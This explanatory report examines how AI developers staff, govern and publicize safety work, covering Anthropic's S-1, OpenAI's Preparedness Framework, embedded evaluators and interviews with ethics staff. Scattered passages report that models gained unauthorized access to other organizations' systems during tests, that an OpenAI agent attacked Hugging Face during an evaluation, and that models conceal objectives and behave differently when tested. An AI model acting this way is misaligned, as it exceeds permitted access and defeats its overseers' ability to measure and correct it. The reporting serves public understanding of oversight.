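Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the securities regulator. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so companies and their lawyers word it carefully. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, mentions safety on its cover. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh its stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. The company calls this structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility.

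According to the same cover, a trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have unusually little control, and Anthropic gives safety as part of the reason they should accept this.

The cover gives no headcount or dollar figure for the commitment, and securities rules would not require Anthropic to give one elsewhere in the document. A company must describe its workforce where that matters to investors and report its research and development spending, but it can include safety in those totals without listing it separately.

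The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

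Several of the warnings Anthropic gave investors concern the work of safety staff. It said that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that AI systems working on their own could act faster than human reviewers can follow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one whose behavior departs from what its developers intended, could undermine that work. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

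If that is right, the number of safety researchers at Anthropic is becoming a poorer guide to how much safety research gets done, because each of them may direct a lot of work done by AI. The number of people available to check the work would matter more, since a company could run ten times as many safety experiments with the same staff and have nobody with time to read the results properly.

Investors who lose money may sue a company on the ground that it hid a risk, and a written warning in the prospectus, even a frightening one, is a good defense. Promises are riskier because investors can hold a company to them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had reason to list everything that might go wrong and to say little about what the company would give up to prevent it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic even warned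 investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Readers of the filing disagreed about how frank it was. Mills called it an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound as much like a normal company as possible. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. The two judgments are compatible, since a company can be open about a danger while saying little about what sales it would give up or how many months of delay it would accept to reduce it. Information about those sacrifices is more useful than warnings of danger for judging how much authority the safety staff have.

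Anthropic also warned investors that its positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", whereas Alphabet and Microsoft had warned about the harm from seeming unethical. The consequences for Anthropic might include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over visas for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic said it still expected to spend money and speak out on AI policy.

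Anthropic had already faced some of these consequences. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company was still fighting the label in court when it filed, and Nolan reports that it warned the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

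A reputation for safety can evidently attract some customers and put off others. The dispute is also better evidence of commitment than anything on the cover of the S-1, because Anthropic stood to lose business by refusing. It shows that the company's leaders would hold to a position under pressure from a customer, but not whether they would do the same under pressure from their own safety researchers.

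As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti writes that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic would have to state who checks AI systems in use and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule the systems. He mainly means the people who supervise AI at Anthropic's customers, but the same questions could also be asked about Anthropic's own safety staff.

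### The case against headcounts

Companies can fairly argue for leaving headcounts out, because much safety work happens outside the safety team, such as when an engineer tightens an agent's permissions or a product manager drops a risky feature. Microsoft puts its champions inside product groups for this reason, and in 2026 it reported that more than 3,000 engineers had attended workshops on how AI agents could go wrong. A count of specialists would miss all of this work. A company could even score better on such a count by moving safety specialists into a separate building, where they have less effect on products.

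Safety research is also hard to separate from other research. A scientist who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and two companies could honestly classify the same job differently. A count of a company's employees would also leave out outside help. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on the most severe ones.

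All this makes it unwise to rank companies by headcount. It is a weaker reason to publish no figures, because a single company's figures can still be compared over time. If Microsoft had kept using the definition behind its figure of 400 and reported the number every year, with full-time staff listed separately, outsiders could have seen whether the team kept up with the company's AI products. Discord, a far smaller company, gave the Senate roughly this kind of record for its trust and safety staff, going back to 2019.

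Independent groups have asked companies for such details. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index and sends them a questionnaire to fill gaps in what they publish. Answering is voluntary, and some companies did not respond in each of the two 2025 editions. The institute can lower a company's grade for not responding, but it cannot compel an answer as Australia's eSafety Commissioner can.

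## What the teams do for recruitment and public image

Few people know how to build or test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the companies competing for those people can all pay very well. Safety work gives a company something else to offer. Many researchers in the field think advanced AI could be very dangerous, and a safety job lets them work on the danger directly. It also gives them access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, which almost no university can match. Engineers with qualms about making models more capable may also be more willing to join a company where colleagues test those models for hazards.

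### A search for a head of preparedness

On December 27, 2025, Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness, at a salary of $555,000 a year (Johnivan, 2025, *Sam Altman*). The job was to study emerging risks, from computer security to mental health. Altman wrote that models were now "so good at computer security they are beginning to find critical vulnerabilities", and appealed to candidates who wanted to "help the world" (*OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*, 2025). He also warned that the job would be stressful, but this probably didn't put off the intended readers, who could take it as a sign that the work mattered.

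OpenAI had not had a dedicated head of preparedness since July 2024, according to Mashable's *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness*. Two executives took over the role jointly, but one left a few months later and the other moved to a different team in July 2025. The post seems to have been empty for about five months before Altman advertised it. Senior people are hard to find, and the rest of the team could keep testing in the meantime. Still, the publicity around the search presented OpenAI as taking AI risks seriously, while the vacancy suggests that it could manage without a leader for this work for much of 2025.

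### Who stays and who moves

The best-known figures on recruitment come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. It calculated what share of each company's hires were still there two years later. The Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop relayed figures from later in 2025 in which SignalFire compared how many engineers each company was hiring with how many it was losing.

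| Company | Hires still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

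SignalFire measured where people went but not why, so the table doesn't prove that safety attracts talent, even though Anthropic is the company most closely associated with safety. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff. Money could also explain some of it. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion by the summer of 2025, so early employees who owned shares had a good reason to stay, whatever they thought of its safety work.

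The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it had few early hires to count. If it had 150, three more departures would have closed the gap. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss. However, the period includes OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, and people may leave a company in turmoil for many reasons.

Other companies with no particular reputation for AI safety also keep their engineers. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* lists Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retention. Meta, which split up its Responsible AI team in 2023, was still hiring two engineers for each one it lost.

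Better evidence would be people turning down higher pay to work somewhere they considered safer. TechRepublic found Anthropic's retention notable because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's enormous pay offers. But Meta's big hiring drive came in the summer of 2025, after the two years that the retention figure covers. None of these figures separate safety researchers from other staff.

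The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), gave no retention figures for individual AI companies. It found that their staffing increasingly resembled that of older technology companies, except that they had a larger share of their staff in recruiting and human resources (9.2 percent), finance and law. Evidently they don't rely on their mission to bring people in, though they would need many recruiters anyway because they were growing fast and poaching from one another.

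### What the teams publish

Safety teams also produce public documents, most prominently the system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. It describes the tests staff ran, their results and the safeguards the company added. Outside researchers can use it to compare models and check whether a company followed its own rules. The card is also part of the product launch, and a long, detailed one makes the company look careful.

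Red-team findings also serve both security and marketing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, used the company's model Claude to scan the code of the Firefox web browser for security flaws. The team then tested whether Claude could work out by itself how to exploit them. The results are a useful warning to people who defend computer networks about what attackers may soon be able to do, and a product demonstration for companies thinking of buying Claude to check their own code.

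Anthropic has connected its safety work to its dealings with government since at least 2023. In a post that year about testing models for biological risks, it cited Amodei's recent Senate testimony on those risks and the testing commitments it had just made at the White House. Research on how to run those tests was useful to other laboratories and also showed officials that Anthropic was keeping its commitments.

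Published research helps with hiring more directly. Scientists build careers on papers, so a company that lets its safety staff publish can recruit people who might otherwise stay at a university. Anthropic runs a separate blog for the Frontier Red Team's findings and has had its models tested by outside organizations, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

A finding can be good publicity and still be true. A flaw in Firefox is real whatever the motives of the people who found it. The bigger worry is that companies choose which findings to publish. It is much more pleasant to publish a finding that makes a model look powerful and its developer watchful than one that shows a safeguard doesn't work and nobody knows how to fix it. Companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing things, as Anthropic did in its S-1 about its models' break-ins, but investors could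 have sued over an omission there. Readers of a company's safety blog usually can't tell what the company left out.

### Where Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sits

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in 2025, according to 1440's summary of a Fortune article. Unlike other AI companies' red teams, it had a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicize its findings widely. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, has pointed out that a red team's place in the organization chart shapes its incentives, according to the institute's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025).

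In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, with a team that studies how people use AI and another that studies AI's effects on the economy. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute and took the title Head of Public Benefit, as eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reported.

The move has advantages for a team that has to deliver bad news. Clark's job does not depend on launching models on time, so he has less reason than a manager responsible for a launch date to play down an alarming test result. But his job does involve informing the public, which might lead the team to favor tests that make a good story. A team in a separate institute may also hear less about what the engineers are building. These are inferences from the organization chart, and good working relationships could matter more. The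 team's results have affected at least one launch, since Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 over a test for help with biological weapons, according to Hvylya's retelling of a TIME investigation.

The team also works on improving models, as well as testing them for danger. In a résumé for a House committee, the team's head, Graham (2025), described the job as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". The two tasks overlap because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn what it could do for a determined criminal. The techniques that bring out a dangerous ability may also help improve the product.

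### Customers and the public

Claims that safety work improves a company's image are easy to find. 1440's summary says Anthropic publishes its red team's findings to build credibility, and the title of the Fortune article described the team as "burnishing the company's reputation for safety". Both describe the purpose of the work, but neither measures whether people trusted Anthropic more, or bought more from it, as a result.

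Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 provides some evidence of how customers actually behave. In the days after the company lost government business over its refusal, its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Some of the new users may have admired the refusal, and others may have first heard of Claude through the widespread news coverage. Either way, they were reacting to a public fight, so their response is weak evidence of whether an ordinary system card or a new safety team wins any customers.

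### David Robinson's resignation

In early October 2026, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported that he had overseen the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. After three and a half years, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. Much of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's safety testing came from documents he worked on, including many of its system cards.

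Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which took its quotations from TechCrunch. He argued that the failures grow as models become more capable, and gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. In his view, more testing before release would not necessarily solve the problem. He thought the industry's measures of whether models share human values were coarse, and warned that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and might behave differently afterward.

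A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which plan slowly and have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

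Trial and error is defensible because people use a new model in ways that no planner would think of, and small early failures can teach a company how to prevent larger ones. The aviation industry learned a great deal from crashes, but it had the help of independent investigators and of regulators who could ground an aircraft, whereas OpenAI's executives decide for themselves how to respond to most of their failures. Delaying the model's release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during an internal evaluation.

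Layers of protection may be harder to build for AI than for a power plant. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, both will fail together only once in 10,000 times. If the same weakness defeats both, the second adds no protection. Unlike a worn valve, a capable AI agent might search for such a weakness, so AI companies could not simply copy the procedures of nuclear engineers. Robinson's proposal could still be right, and those engineers know a lot about failures with a common cause.

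OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said the company was tightening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. News that week gave his reply some support. According to Constantin, OpenAI had just shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. But several of the improvements Pusateri listed were responses to earlier failures, which is the pattern Robinson was criticizing. He did not address the point about hiring people from other dangerous industries.

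Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone. He resigned shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, though TechCrunch reported no connection. A week later he repeated to NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but left because, he wrote, he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He had helped write the company's safety rules and reported on its compliance with them 12 times, but by his own account this gave him little influence over how fast the company moved or whom it hired. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company. That same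 week, AI executives met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to adopt more safety controls.

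## Who decides whether a model is released

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers advise and the chief executive decides whether to release a model. The other large developers have published comparable rules, most of which also leave the decision to senior managers, although some don't clearly identify which managers.

### One model's path through OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI assessed Astra, the first model to reach the top of the framework's danger scale. The steps below follow the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

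Staff first decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only OpenAI's employees will use, if the agents are a big enough advance. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes the final decision. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to mass harm.

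Testers then run automated evaluations and compare the scores with thresholds, set in advance, that indicate possible danger. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined criminal might get around refusals. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. It then judges whether the model has reached one of two levels, High or Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

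Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. It had not specified these when it published the rules, but said it expected to update them before any model became Critical. OpenAI was therefore still rewriting its framework when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. That is an awkward time to write such rules, though it may also be when engineers best understand what the rules have to cover.

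Next, staff compile a report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the advisory group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who objected too often might not be reappointed.

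The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, so he would have helped to review his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It can now require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would have allowed the launch.

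Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the committee's power as "final authority" over releases. The committee can make the final decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a launch. If the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

Christiano sits on the committee and on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can probably tell a strong safeguards report from a weak one. He also advises the US government's AI testing center, where he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. His appointment gives the committee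 more expertise, but the chief executive still makes the first decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and will record why it considers the risk acceptable. For details of who decides, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. The main addition is in Europe, where the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee these risks.

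Both documents focus on deployment, but a model can do damage before it is deployed, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) could continue. It hoped eventually to have full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable), but its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star".

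In November, after pausing some of its most advanced work that fall, OpenAI described two reviews of a model, one before it moves from research to staff use and one before its public release. A central system can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes give safety staff earlier chances to object. How much authority they add depends on who runs the reviews and who is allowed to order a halt.

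### What outside evaluators can see

Outside testers used to see models mainly near the end of development. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organizations early versions to test for abilities such as hacking and deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing at that stage can catch a dangerous product, but would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is correct.

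Outside evaluators had begun to get more access by early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a study of AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the study, the companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators the access an employee would have. Altman made the same promise on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's first agreements, two months later, were narrower:

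- Apollo could send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. They would work under "scoped rules of access", as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, got six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

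Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, the accord AI companies had signed at the White House. A new program may reasonably start small, and OpenAI could still widen it. Apollo also won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers may at least learn what it was not allowed to see.

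Even full access would give the evaluators information but no power to decide whether a model is released. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. An evaluator can embarrass a company into delaying a launch by publishing a damning report, but only if the report comes out before the launch.

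### The other developers

The table shows the formal arrangements in each company's published framework as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Testing teams, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Nobody named; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision first |
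| Google DeepMind | Testing and safety teams | An "appropriate" governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Nobody named | Nobody named |

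The last column should be read with some caution because a company's directors can normally overrule its managers, whether or not a safety document mentions this power. At Meta, that power is limited in practice because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

Anthropic came closest to giving someone with a safety title the right to decide. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer jointly had the final say on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, became the responsible scaling officer in October 2024. A founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager can, but a chief science officer also wants the company's models to succeed, so this arrangement falls short of an independent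 check.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses Anthropic's directors, does not vote on model releases. It can influence them only slowly, by changing who sits on the board. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and to have outsiders review some of them. Losing the firm commitment may matter to safety staff as much as a change in who decides. An officer who wants to refuse a launch can point to a firm rule, but if the rule is flexible,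 the officer has to win an argument about competitors, whom the people running the business probably know more about.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a model that had reached one of the listed danger levels could go on general release only after a governance body found its safety case adequate. The company gave examples of such bodies but did not say which one would handle a particular model. Microsoft assigned the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance program. xAI named areas of risk that should have an owner but did not say who would approve a launch.

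### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. For each score, they recorded the relevant passages and their reasons so that others can check the grading.

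Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all those graded would have scored 75 percent. This gap was the widest of the four areas graded, and it suggests that better governance is achievable, because other companies have already written down most of what a typical company lacks. Companies can also appoint a risk officer without the new science that testing for unknown dangers may require.

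Few of the twelve companies had appointed an executive risk officer, at least on paper, and the median score on this measure was zero. Anthropic got 75 percent for its responsible scaling officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25 percent each for mentioning a similar role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating plainly that its advisers cannot block a launch.

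Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which researchers think could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

These scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the scoring involved judgment. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of them, so a company that manages risk well in some other way might get little credit. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

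### The joint safety board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a review process that became known as the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board reviewed models above an agreed level of capability before their first release, and that it had reviewed GPT-4. Two episodes from around the time of GPT-4 raise doubts about how well the process worked.

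The first concerns Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

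OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the missing approval by chance. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned it.

In the second episode, Hagey reports, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the records and found that it had approved only one. Toner said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

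Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's November 2023 dismissal and concluded that the earlier board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion does not settle whether what Altman told the directors about the three approvals was true. If it was untrue, he could have made an honest mistake about which reviews were complete.

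On paper, the joint board had a stronger right of review than OpenAI's advisory group has now, because it was supposed to review a model before release. But Microsoft could run a test without that review, and OpenAI's directors depended on management to tell them whether a review had happened. A company could prevent unreviewed tests on customers with software that blocks their access to a new model until the reviewers approve it. Directors could rely less on management by getting the records directly from the reviewers.

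### Executives or an independent veto

There is a good case for leaving the final decision with executives. Somebody has to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and a safety panel might refuse too often, because it would be blamed for a disaster but much less for delaying a useful medical tool by a year. Executives can also act quickly. Under the rule that OpenAI's advisers cannot filibuster, the chief executive can approve a risky launch despite their objections, but can also withdraw a model immediately, without calling a meeting. Having one person decide also makes it clear whom to hold responsible.

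A veto could also make testers' advice worse, because product teams may be less candid with a tester who can cancel their project.

One argument for an independent veto is that executives gain from a launch in ways that the people exposed to its risks do not. Executives own shares and compete with rivals, and after a stock market listing they will also report quarterly results. They may sincerely judge a risk acceptable when somebody without those interests would not. Stelling and colleagues note that other dangerous industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Some mistakes are also permanent, because a developer cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

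Independence is hard to arrange, however. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and Apollo has carried out several joint studies with it. Even when a body has formal power, its decisions may not stand. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last.

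A government is harder for a company to overrule than its own safety team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman told staff in 2026 that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, and that officials would approve access customer by customer. The review was officially voluntary. This case shows that a large developer can work under outside approval, but officials have their own interests, and the public has little chance to check their reasons when they make a request in private.

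A temporary hold might provide much of the benefit of a veto with fewer drawbacks. For example, the head of testing could be allowed to stop a launch for two weeks, and only the board's safety committee could lift the hold early. Executives would still make the decision in most cases, but they could no longer overrule a serious objection without the directors hearing of it. Two weeks is a long delay when competitors release models every month or two, so companies would probably resist, and testers would have to use holds sparingly to avoid losing the right to them.

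## What ethics staff say about their influence on products

Ethics staff can rarely order a product team to do anything, so they have to persuade it. Most of what outsiders know about how well this works comes from interviews.

### Whom the researchers talked to

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork at industry meetings and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics across a technology company or had made it a personal mission. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people whose work on responsible AI directly affected products. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers on the 2020 study, later led the Twitter ethics group that Musk cut in 2022. Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues followed with studies of similar size.

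| Study | People interviewed | Where they worked | Interviews recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Companies with over 1,000 employees and a base in California | Not stated |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | 19 organizations, mostly American | 11 |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, including four in machine learning who did not focus on ethics | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | 21 |
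| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, from February to July 2023 | Eight companies; half the interviewees came from three social media companies | 22 |

These studies use small samples of people who chose to talk. The researchers found many of them through personal contacts and referrals, so some interviewees may know one another and share the same complaints. All are anonymous, so an outsider can't tell whether one person appears in two studies.

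Interviews could understate or overstate the influence of ethics staff. Frustrated staff may be more willing to be interviewed, but those who lost the worst disputes may have signed agreements that stop them from describing what happened. Companies with the strictest contracts are probably underrepresented.

### One concern, from discovery to launch

No interviewee described a single problem from beginning to end, but together the accounts give a fairly consistent picture of what happens to one.

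Ethics staff first have to find out that a product exists. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed was on a team with engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members searched the company for products to work on. Others learned of plans from friendly colleagues. A manager in a group developing new AI technology said that other teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. Getting access to the product can also be hard. One ethics team couldn't test the version that customers would use, so its members wrote scripts to scrape data from their own company's product.

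They then have to convince the product manager, who controls the schedule and often the money, but may never have heard of them. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them knew of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts, but a later study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), found a similar problem. Some product managers, usually at larger companies, said they had not acted on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. If the ethics team is waiting for the product manager to decide, nobody deals with the problem.

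Some managers don't believe they have a problem. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva (they changed all the names) said he had never needed the fairness team because his company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

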